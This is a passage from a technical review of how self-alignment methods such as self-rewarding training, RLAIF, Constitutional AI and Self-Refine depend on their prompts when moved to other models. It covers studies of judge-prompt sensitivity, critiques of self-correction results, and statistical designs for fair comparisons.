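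For each new question, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times. A program averaged the grades and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, or dropped the question if the scores were equal. The model was then trained on these pairs with DPO, using 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds.

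Training also contributed to this result. Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,630 examples of grading in exactly this format, keeping only those whose scores ranked the answers as human raters had. They say this step is not strictly necessary but improves the results. Copying the prompt to another model without this training therefore reproduces only part of their setup.

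### What RLAIF varied

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models choose between two summaries or two chat replies. They varied whether the judge prompt gave brief instructions or ones as detailed as those for human raters, whether it included worked examples, and whether it required the model to reason before choosing. They compared the models' choices with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

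Asking the judge to reason consistently raised its agreement with the human raters, while detailed instructions and examples helped only on some tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore chose the best prompt separately for each task. Finding these prompts required human preferences, which a self-alignment pipeline is supposed to do without.

Their measure of agreement depends only on which answer the judge gives the higher probability. The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, trains on the probabilities themselves, as in Constitutional AI. So a change in wording that moved a judge's preference from 0.95 to 0.55 would weaken the training signal without changing the agreement.

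The order of the two answers affected smaller judges more, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Still, human raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 68% of comparisons when the judge was the same size as the model being trained, compared with 71% when the judge was much larger. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, apparently including the prompt, so this is some evidence that a judge prompt can move to a smaller model with little loss in quality. The evidence covers only summaries and a single model family from 2023.

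### Equivalent wordings on current judges

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how wording affects 25 judges, most of them recent models. They gave each judge 880 human-labeled items and two instructions that ask for the same decision. In one pair, the instructions begin "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both ask for a yes or no.

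A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, even at a temperature of zero. They therefore subtracted this noise:

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between two wordings.

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table gives averages over the judges that gave the same rating to a repeated prompt at least 90% of the time.

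| Task | Form of the verdict | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two answers | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of less than two points as too small to matter in practice. They also grouped the judges by company, because models from one company tend to behave alike. With this grouping, the loss clearly exceeded two points on only the first two tasks.

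The coherence ratings are most like the grades in Self-Rewarding Language Models, and the choice between two answers is most like the grading in Constitutional AI. Much of the difference between the two comes from the scale. When the researchers merged the five ratings into high and low, the drop for coherence shrank to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point. A one-point change would hardly matter to someone reading a single score, but it could decide which of four similar answers ranks first.

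Judge models also differed widely in how much rewording affected them. When they chose between two answers, rewording the prompt lowered Llama 4 Scout's result by 13.1 points and Gemma 4 31B's by only 0.4. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the larger models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording. Testing a prompt on the source model's judge is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the target model's judge.

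How a pipeline runs its judge also affects consistency. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received the coherence items in batches of 50, agreement between repeats of the same prompt fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent effect of rewording shrank to 12.4 points, but only because repeats of the same prompt gave different results so often. Anyone who measured only the effect of rewording could mistake the noisier setup for the more reliable one.

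Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement, and the 25 judges include no OpenAI model. The researchers fixed a worse fault in an earlier version, which they withdrew. The right answer had always come first, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfect.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges of pairs of good answers to the same question. In one experiment, each judge compared the answers to ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority choice was the same under both prompts on eight of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. With so few questions, eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The second prompt also adds step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differ in more than wording.

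Some of the changed majorities could be noise. When the prompt was identical and the temperature was 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Taking the majority of 20 trials removes most of this noise. Yagubyan estimates that it matches the verdict of 50 trials about 97% of the time, so noise alone would change perhaps one majority in the 20 comparisons, whereas five changed.

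This effect is much larger than the 4.5 points in *JudgeSense*, possibly because the two studies chose answers differently. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality, while *JudgeSense* used only pairs on which human raters had a clear majority. A self-alignment pipeline usually compares several answers from one model to the same question, and many of these will be close in quality. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as Yuan and colleagues did, should help, but only when the scores reflect a real difference.

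### When the best prompt depends on what the judge is grading

A judge prompt may also suit one model's answers better than another's. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges graded plans for calling software tools, and a program supplied reference scores. The team compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asks for JSON and explains each of four criteria.

When Qwen3-32B graded plans by Llama-3.3-70B, the structured prompt brought its scores 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the reference. When QwQ-32B graded plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but on hard requests the structured prompt moved scores 0.8 points further from the reference. Both the judge and the model that wrote the plans changed between the two tests, so either could explain the difference. The structured prompt also contains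 more guidance, so the tests measure the effect of content as well as format.

Another test changed only the default score. The standard prompt without a reference answer has judges start from full marks. On hard requests, starting from half marks instead improved six judges' average agreement by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B's, but by at most one point for the other three generators. Verma and colleagues conclude that the full-marks default gives weak generators too much credit. Weakness cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-5.4's plans had slightly lower reference scores than Llama-3.1-8B's on these requests, yet starting from half marks improved agreement on them by only half a point. Still, a default that did no harm with a large source model could inflate a small target model's grades, and self-rewarding would then train the model on those inflated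 grades.

The advice to make a judge reason first has not carried over well either. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its agreement with the reference by at most 0.3 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the effect depends on the kind of verdict. One of the four judges they tested was Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for grading. When it rated answers one at a time and a program averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, it picked the answer that people preferred 72.1% of the time with reasoning and 81.6% without. When it named the better of two answers, it scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without.

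Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge settles on a score while it reasons, which puts nearly all the probability on that score and removes slight preferences. Picking the better of two answers is harder for a small judge, and there reasoning seems to help more than it hurts. RLAIF's judges also chose between two answers, so its result fits this pattern. Keeping RLAIF's request for reasoning but switching to single ratings could make the judge worse.

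In the same study, GPT-4o had to put its verdict, such as a greater-than sign, inside double square brackets when choosing between two answers. The three smaller models often omitted the brackets, so the researchers gave them a prompt that did not ask for any. The task stayed the same, but the change in format meant that GPT-4o and the smaller models did not take quite the same test.

If their program still found no valid verdict, it recorded a tie, or the minimum score of 1 when the judge was rating answers. In a self-rewarding pipeline with the same rule, a score of 1 would often be the lowest of the four scores, so a missing bracket or label in the judge's output could make a good answer the rejected example.

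### From a changed grade to the trained model

Suppose that a model writes four answers to a question about removing a wine stain. The average grades below are invented.

| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| B | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the first wording, the program builds a pair in which A is preferred to D. The second wording changes one grade, so the program instead builds a pair in which B is preferred to A. A moves from preferred to rejected, and D is dropped from the data.

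For each pair, DPO reduces the loss −log σ(m), where m is the margin defined earlier and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At the start of training, m is zero and the slope of the loss is −½, so training pushes the model towards the preferred answer. Swapping the pair's labels pushes the model by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If a share ε of all labels is wrong at random, the average initial push is (1 − 2ε)/2. With Yagubyan's 13.6% as ε, the push would keep about 73% of its full strength and still be in the right direction. The formula no longer holds later in training, and the model may start to memorise the wrong labels. Using more pairs or grading each answer several times reduces the effect of random errors.

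Collecting more training pairs does not average out a consistent bias in the judge. If a prompt's wording makes the judge favour the longer of two similar answers, training on more pairs strengthens that preference in the model. Repeating the prompt will not expose the bias, because the judge makes the same error each time. In the next round, the model writes longer answers, the same judge grades them, and the bias can grow.

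*JudgeSense* counts changed verdicts but does not show which kind of answer benefits from them, so its figures cannot distinguish these two cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by grading the same answers under both wordings and comparing the winners' length, tone and refusal rate. A wording that favours refusals would be especially concerning in a pipeline meant to reduce harm.

### The inherited prompt on smaller models

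Later work often reused the five-point prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses it to build preference pairs and keeps the point for responses written from an AI assistant's perspective.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested the original method on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They kept the prompt and first trained the models on 2,000 grading examples. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the judge built from the Mistral-7B base model was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the judge built from Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%. Both figures leave out pairs the judge scored equally.

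The table follows Mistral-7B-Instruct through three rounds of self-rewarding. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's tendency to prefer long answers.

| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1.85 |

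After the first round, nearly all of the apparent progress came from longer answers. A judge with a consistent bias towards long answers would produce this result, but the judge prompt may not be the cause. In the same paper, the Mistral-7B base model's answers became 24% longer with the five-point judge and 37% longer with a separate reward model that uses no judge prompt.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the five-point prompt with two templates that ask the judge to choose between two answers. They run each template with the answers in both orders and average the four results. They also penalise length and train only on pairs where the judge agrees with the preference implied by the model's own DPO margin. Their method raised the base model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while the earlier method with the five-point prompt left it almost unchanged at 10.7%.

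The extra judge prompts account for little of this. Without them in the last round, the win rate was 23.8%, and the difference could be due to chance on a test of 805 questions. But the model had already been through two rounds with all four prompts, so leaving out the extra ones from the start might have lowered the win rate more.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) changes the judge because existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues had seen no improvement there with their own method. The new judge assesses each step of a solution, whereas under the five-point prompt a wrong solution could score highly if it was clear and relevant.

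Mistral-7B's poor results as a judge could mean that the model is too weak for the job or that the prompt does not suit it. Wang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on RewardBench, using a scale from 1 to 9. It scored 60.4% when they had it reason and took its single most likely score, about the same as in Zhou and colleagues' test. It scored 72.1% when they left out the reasoning and averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. The comparison is rough because the two studies count ties differently and Zhou and colleagues had trained their judge further. It suggests, though, that at least part of the problem lay in how Zhou and colleagues asked for the grade and read it.

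## Self-correction gains traced to weak starting prompts

Studies of self-correction usually compare a model's revised answer with its first one. If the critique or revision prompt contains an instruction that the first prompt left out, the revision may be better only because the model has now received that instruction. Several researchers have re-examined published gains for this problem. Anyone porting a method to a new model can put the missing instruction in the first prompt, and the extra steps may then add little.

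### Self-Refine's three prompts

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, without any training. Each step has its own prompt. With M as the model, x as the task and ‖ for joining texts, the steps are

first answer: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

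The model therefore sees all its earlier answers and comments when it revises. The loop runs for at most four rounds. The comments in the feedback prompt's worked examples point to a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change.

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, but the gains varied widely. In mathematics they never exceeded 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was "everything looks good". In constrained generation, where the model must write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%.

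The content of the feedback clearly mattered. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. But specific feedback also contains more information about what the task requires, and this comparison doesn't test whether that information would have worked just as well in the first prompt.

### The same prompts on Vicuna-13B

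Madaan and colleagues also ran their prompts unchanged on Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations. Vicuna followed the first prompt consistently but often failed to write feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, the model often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation instead of revising.

In their example, the task is to turn "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a negative review. Vicuna's first attempt was fine, but it then produced empty feedback, which crashed the program. On the next attempt it wrote about a Las Vegas hotel from the worked examples. After that it praised the hotel in a reply that opened with a label for an assistant's turn, which presumably came from the conversations in Vicuna's training data. These errors seem to come at least partly from giving a long plain-text prompt to a model trained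 to chat.

In another test, Vicuna wrote the first solutions to maths problems, and ChatGPT gave feedback and revised them. Accuracy rose from 24.18% to 40.5%, which shows that a different model could use the prompts, but not why Vicuna couldn't. Vicuna may have failed because it is a weaker model, because the prompts are better suited to OpenAI's models, which Madaan and colleagues mainly used, or both. ChatGPT may also have solved some problems afresh instead of correcting Vicuna's work. It solved 74.8% of such problems at its first attempt, so asking it to solve them directly would have worked much better than having it revise Vicuna's solutions.

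The researchers suspect that training on conversations left Vicuna worse at learning from examples in a prompt, and add that it may need more prompt engineering. The test with supplied feedback rules out poor feedback as the only problem, but it still used the original revision prompt. Rewriting the three prompts as turns in Vicuna's chat template would have been a natural next test.

### A requirement missing from the first prompt

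*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the constrained-generation task. The original first prompt contains ten word lists, each followed by a sentence, and then the new list. It has no instruction to use every word in the sentence, but the feedback prompt requires the model to identify missing words.

Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". They then applied the original feedback and revision prompts to the answers. The table gives the share of required words that appeared in the output.

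| Version | First answer | After self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0% | 67.0% | +23.0 |
| Original prompts, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% | +8.1 |
| Improved first prompt, original later prompts | 81.8% | 75.1% | −6.7 |

With the improved prompt, a single call beat the rerun's seven calls by more than 20 points, and self-correction then made the result worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that when the first prompt is good, feedback acts as an additional prompt that can lead the model away from its best answer.

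The new prompt did more than add the missing requirement, though. It asks for a paragraph instead of a sentence, which leaves more room for 30 words, and the version in the paper has no worked examples. The drop after self-correction may also be partly due to combining the new first prompt with later prompts written for the old one. The examples in the old revision prompt are all single sentences, so a model that imitates them may shorten its paragraph and lose words. The original comparison is still flawed, because a one-line instruction was enough to beat the self-correction result.

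The first two rows are also relevant to porting, because the gain shrank by nearly two-thirds even though the prompts were the same and the rerun used a dated version of the same OpenAI model. Some of the drop may be chance, but the first answers had also improved, which left less to correct.

GPT-4's results in *Self-Refine* also suggest that the first prompt was weak. On this task GPT-4 started at 15%, below both ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.5 (28%), and reached 45% after self-refinement. GPT-4 was probably not the worst of the three at including words from a list, but it may have imitated the short example sentences more closely. A clearer instruction might have helped as much as self-refinement, which Madaan and colleagues believe unlocks the potential of stronger models.

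### When the later prompts add no information

Huang and colleagues also tested reasoning tasks, where a request to check the answer adds no information about the task. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on primary-school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. Earlier studies had reported gains on such tasks because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, the scores rose to 84.3% and 89.7%.

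They tried three feedback prompts on Llama-2-70b-chat, with 200 questions from each test. The scores are for one round of self-correction.

| Feedback prompt | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| No self-correction | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Decide whether the answer is correct and, if not, find the problems | 46.5% | 26.0% |
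| Verify the answer and explain | 58.0% | 24.0% |

All three critique prompts did harm, but the amount varied widely, and the least harmful prompt for maths was the most harmful for common sense. Each prompt is only a sentence or two long, so a carefully tuned one might do better. Self-correction can look useless because the critique prompt is weak, although a weak first prompt can also make it look effective.

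### Weak first prompts in other studies

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar checks to a much wider set of papers. They call a comparison fair if it starts from the best answers the model can write with all the information available to the later steps. They call it unfair if the first prompt is needlessly weak, and unrealistic if it uses the correct answers, since anyone who already had those wouldn't need the model.

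Their list of problem cases includes Self-Refine, Constitutional AI, and two methods published in 2023, RCI and Reflexion. RCI has a model criticise and improve its output on computer tasks, and Reflexion has a model write reflections on its failed attempts.

| Method | Correct answers used during correction? | Weak first prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | Yes, to decide when to stop | Not listed as a problem |
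| Reflexion (one question-answering test) | Yes, in the feedback | Not listed as a problem |
| Constitutional AI's revisions | No | Yes, it does not ask the model to avoid harm |
| Self-Refine | No | Yes, some instructions or examples are weak or wrong |

In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the first prompt lists the desired traits of a reply but defines "interesting" as "not interesting" and "engaging" as not very engaging. This looks like a copying mistake, because nearly the same phrases appear in the feedback prompt as comments on bad replies. One of the first prompt's worked examples has the reply "That's just the way it is", which scores 17 out of 30 in the feedback prompt. The first prompt therefore leads the model to write replies that the feedback prompt leads it to mark down.

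This task also produced the largest gain in the *Self-Refine* paper, from 25.4% to 74.6% with GPT-4. The two figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the same head-to-head comparisons, with the revised reply winning about three-quarters of them. Some of those wins must be due to the faulty first prompt, but we can't tell how many without testing a corrected version.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks with its own prompted feedback under fair conditions. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than writing, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They also include constrained generation in this group, which makes it more surprising that self-correction lowered the score on that task in Huang and colleagues' test. This adds to the suspicion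 that the old revision prompt didn't suit the new paragraphs.

### How far the objection applies to Constitutional AI

The criticism of Constitutional AI is correct, though limited. Adding a sentence to the first prompt to ask for a harmless answer might have removed much of the harm. The difference between the first answers and the revisions therefore overstates what critique and revision contribute. The same may be true of the versions adapted for smaller models.

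Constitutional AI uses revision to make training data, so beating the best possible prompt is not its only aim. Its developers want a model that gives harmless answers without any special instruction. Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge this use by citing the method as an example of self-training. A harmful first answer can even be useful. Hugging Face's port used the first answers as the rejected answers in its training pairs, and a safer starting prompt would have reduced the contrast within each pair.

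Huang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to reasoning. They note that models can judge whether an answer is inappropriate even when they struggle to find errors in their reasoning. Their negative results in maths are therefore weak evidence about whether models can revise their answers to make them less harmful.

Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If the aim is to produce training data, an alternative is to put the principles in the first prompt and train on the answers. Self-Align does this, but its published results come from different models, questions and principles, so they can't show which kind of data is better. A fair test would be to train separate copies of the same base model on each kind. The outcome is hard to predict because a model told to avoid harm from the start might refuse too often, while one that revises a full answer might keep its harmless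 parts.

Bell and colleagues' experiment with Tulu-3-8B does use a strong baseline, because the untrained model had the same principles in its system prompt. It still usually lost to the trained model, so stating the principles up front was not enough to match the training. However, the training also drew on examples from GPT-4.1, so the gain did not come from the procedure alone.

### Newer benchmarks

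*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. After its first answer, each model received up to four requests to refine it further, or to stop if nothing was left to improve. GPT-4.1 checked every version against about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

The requests add no information about the task, so they can't have improved scores by supplying an instruction missing from the starting prompt. Scores also changed little, by between −2.5 and +2.6 points across all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. This extends Huang and colleagues' finding to newer models and to tasks other than maths. However, every model got the same short request, with no separate critique step, and Lee and colleagues accept that other prompts might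 give different results.

The pass rate also misses some losses. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate barely changed, from 8.1% to 7.9%, but the share of criteria its answers met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. The model may have introduced errors, and it may sometimes have commented on its previous answer instead of writing a complete new one, which can also spoil revisions in a self-alignment pipeline.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues showed two models the full list of criteria from the second turn onwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one turn, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.7% to 45.0%. They conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That may be true, but the criteria, most of which the team derived from reference answers, also describe the task in far more detail than the original question. Without a run that includes the criteria in the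 first prompt, we can't tell how much of the gain required a second attempt. The same problem arises when a model first sees a constitution at the critique step.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) are more positive about self-correction in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares published correction methods with a plain prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason in steps. The table shows average accuracy over several models, with roughly 100 questions per test. The CoVe method has the model verify parts of its answer separately.

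| Test | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 86.5% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 80.8% | 83.3% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2% | 60.2% | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 75.1% | 72.6% | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 16.5% | 40.7% | 37.4% |

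On GSM8K, asking for reasoning in the first prompt produced nearly all of the gain. This may also explain why Huang and colleagues saw no improvement on the same test, since their first prompt already asked the model to explain its reasoning. On AQUA and MATH, the chain-of-thought prompt didn't help but both correction methods did, so a missing request for reasoning can't explain those gains, although some other fault in the plain prompt might.

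The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but both starting prompts scored lower. Either the prompts were unsuitable or the scoring program missed many of the answers. A correction method could then gain 20 points just by getting the model to state its answer in a form the program can read.

CorrectBench also shows that a port can lower accuracy when it leaves out something a method's prompts rely on. Reflexion raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 89.9% with external tools, but lowered it to 67.6% without them. Tie and colleagues point out that Reflexion's designers intended it to use tools.

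Research in 2026 has shifted from whether self-correction works in general to when it works. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task, and mentions that models can check whether an answer satisfies explicit constraints. A written principle is such a constraint, though usually vaguer than a list of required words. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests a gate that decides, for each question, whether to keep the first answer or accept the revision. In some cases the gate beat both always keeping the first answer and always revising it, but in others it was less accurate than always keeping the first answer. A pipeline that trains on every revision also trains on the ones that made an answer worse.

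## Study designs that separate the method from the prompt

A method moved to another model can perform poorly because of the method itself, the borrowed prompts or chance. A study can separate these explanations only if its designers plan the comparisons in advance and test more than one prompt.

### The method's effect on a model

Let A(M, p) be the score of model M with prompt p, as in the formula for the transfer gap. For a self-alignment pipeline, p stands for the complete set of prompts the pipeline uses. Take k such sets for the method, p₁ to pₖ, and k prompts for the baseline, b₁ to bₖ. The method's effect on M is the difference between the two averages:

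effect(M) = (1/k) Σ A(M, pᵢ) − (1/k) Σ A(M, bᵢ).

The baseline prompts need to vary as much as the method's prompts, and in the same ways. They should also state the same principles, because leaving comparable instructions out of the baseline inflated earlier self-correction results.

Many studies instead compare one hand-picked prompt for the method with one for the baseline. Each prompt's score is its side's average plus a deviation d, so this comparison measures

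A(M, p) − A(M, b) = effect(M) + d(p) − d(b).

Score differences between prompts can easily be larger than the method's effect. Sclar and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about four points across equivalent formats. If scores in a new study vary that much, the difference in score between one random prompt from each condition has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A method with no effect would then appear to help or hurt by at least that much about a third of the time. Averaging over ten prompts per condition reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.8 points.

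Comparing a method's carefully written original prompts with paraphrases of a baseline prompt would favour the method. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the instructions of existing benchmarks, giving roughly 200 versions per task. On four older OpenAI models, the benchmark's own instruction beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Generating both sides' prompts in the same way avoids this bias. People don't have to check every prompt, because between 84% and 90% of the study's paraphrases were correct, and removing the faulty ones hardly changed how the models ranked.

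Whether to use the average or the best score depends on the purpose. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B both reached 74% with their best paraphrase but averaged only 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for judging how robust a model is, and the best score for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product. Someone who intends to tune a self-alignment pipeline before using it is in the developer's position, so the relevant comparison is between a tuned method and an equally tuned baseline.

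### A worked port

The figures in this table are invented. They could be the percentage of answers that satisfy a written set of principles.

| Condition | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 60 | 59 |
| Baseline tuned for this model | 66 | 65 |
| Method with prompts tuned on the source model | 72 | 58 (verbatim port) |
| Method with prompts tuned on the target model | Not tested | 67 (re-tuned port) |

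The method scores 12 points above the untuned baseline on the source model (72 vs. 60) and 1 point below it on the target (58 vs. 59). The method's inventors would publish the 12-point gain. Someone who ran only the verbatim port would find the 1-point loss and might conclude that the method fails on the new model.

When both the method and the baseline are tuned, the method gains 6 points over the baseline on the source model (72 − 66) and 2 points on the target (67 − 65), a third as much. Half of the published +12 therefore came from tuning, which helps the baseline too.

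The target model scores 58 with the source model's prompts and 67 with its own, a transfer gap of −9. This gap accounts for nine points of the 13-point fall from +12 to −1. The other four come from the drop in the method's effect from +6 to +2. Tuning the baseline added six points on both models, so it explains none of the fall.

Running the source model's tuned baseline prompt on the target would make the −9 easier to interpret. If that prompt scored 60, the baseline would have a transfer gap of −5, and much of the method's loss would be the ordinary loss from moving a tuned prompt. If it scored 65, the baseline would have no gap, and the method's prompts would be unusually hard to move.

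Measuring the +2 reliably also takes a large test, because only questions on which the two conditions get different results help to separate them. If the results differ on 20% of the questions, a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and reducing that to one point takes about 2,000 questions. Even then, the result applies to one tuned prompt on each side. Repeating the tuning from different starting prompts and averaging the results would show whether the +2 comes from the method or from one lucky search.

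### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose that ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and that a researcher scores each one on its own 200 questions. Chance gives every measured score a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 75%, which is five points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

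Scoring all ten prompts on the same 200 questions reduces the problem, because an easy batch of questions raises every score together. The inflation in the top score then depends on how often the prompts get different results. If any two of them differ on 21% of the questions, half the rate for independent prompts, the top score is about 3.5 points too high. Scoring the top-scoring prompt on fresh questions removes the inflation on average, since luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. The new score still has a standard error of 3.2 points.

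In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how far selection scores exceed real accuracy when models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen2.5 model proposed four new versions of its instruction and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang used the same set in every round and measured real accuracy on 600 other questions. The final instruction's score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above its real accuracy when the set had 16 questions, and one to five points above when it had 256.

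Established prompt optimisers have the same problem if a user treats their validation scores as results. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, one of the optimisers from the chess study, with 16 validation questions and Qwen3.5-4B as the task model. The validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, where the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' queries, where the real gain was 1.2. This does not cast doubt on the scores GEPA's inventors published, because those came from separate test sets.

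Holding back a small set of questions for a final test reduces the average error in the estimated gain. When the researchers scored the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh questions, the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is small enough to expose a false gain of 20 points but too large to confirm the 2-point gain in the worked port. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) similarly finds that correcting leaderboards for selection reduces the inflation in scores but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

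Selecting prompts by their scores distorts the transfer gap more than the comparison between method and baseline. Suppose that tuning on the target model inflated the scores of both the re-tuned port and the tuned baseline by five points. Their true scores would be 62 and 60, and the method's effect would still be +2. The transfer gap, however, would shrink from −9 to −4, because the borrowed prompt was not selected on the target model and its score would not be inflated. Equal tuning therefore protects the comparison between method and baseline, as long as both searches try a similar number of prompts and have similar noise, but the transfer gap needs to be measured on questions that were not used for tuning.

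### Testing many prompts on a small budget

Running every prompt on every question soon becomes expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce PromptEval, which runs a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. It gives each prompt i a strength θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and in its simplest form assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

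The program spreads the runs so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. It then estimates each prompt's strength and each question's difficulty from the observed answers, and uses these estimates to predict the missing answers. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt, such as the number of line breaks, to estimate its strength.

PromptEval was tested against complete results for 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. It accurately estimated the distribution of scores over all 100 templates, using about as much compute as two ordinary runs with a single template. The median was easy to estimate, but the scores of the very best and worst templates took more runs.

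The simplest form of PromptEval's model assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. But a critique prompt might catch more violent content while missing more bad legal advice, and the model would then predict the untested results badly for both. Fitting the model separately for each kind of harm could reduce this risk.

Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the judge prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the instructions for comparing answers and had it assess four models of similar ability. The order of the models changed in 36% of the versions. Some versions raised every model's scores, which does no harm when the method and the baseline share judge prompts. Changes in order are more serious because one judge prompt could put the method ahead and another the baseline. A port that relies on a judge therefore needs several judge prompts as well as several critique prompts.

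### Crossing models, methods and prompts

In a crossed design, every model runs every prompt for every method. Each score can then be written as a sum:

score = overall average + model + method + (method × model) + prompt + (prompt × model) + question effects + noise.

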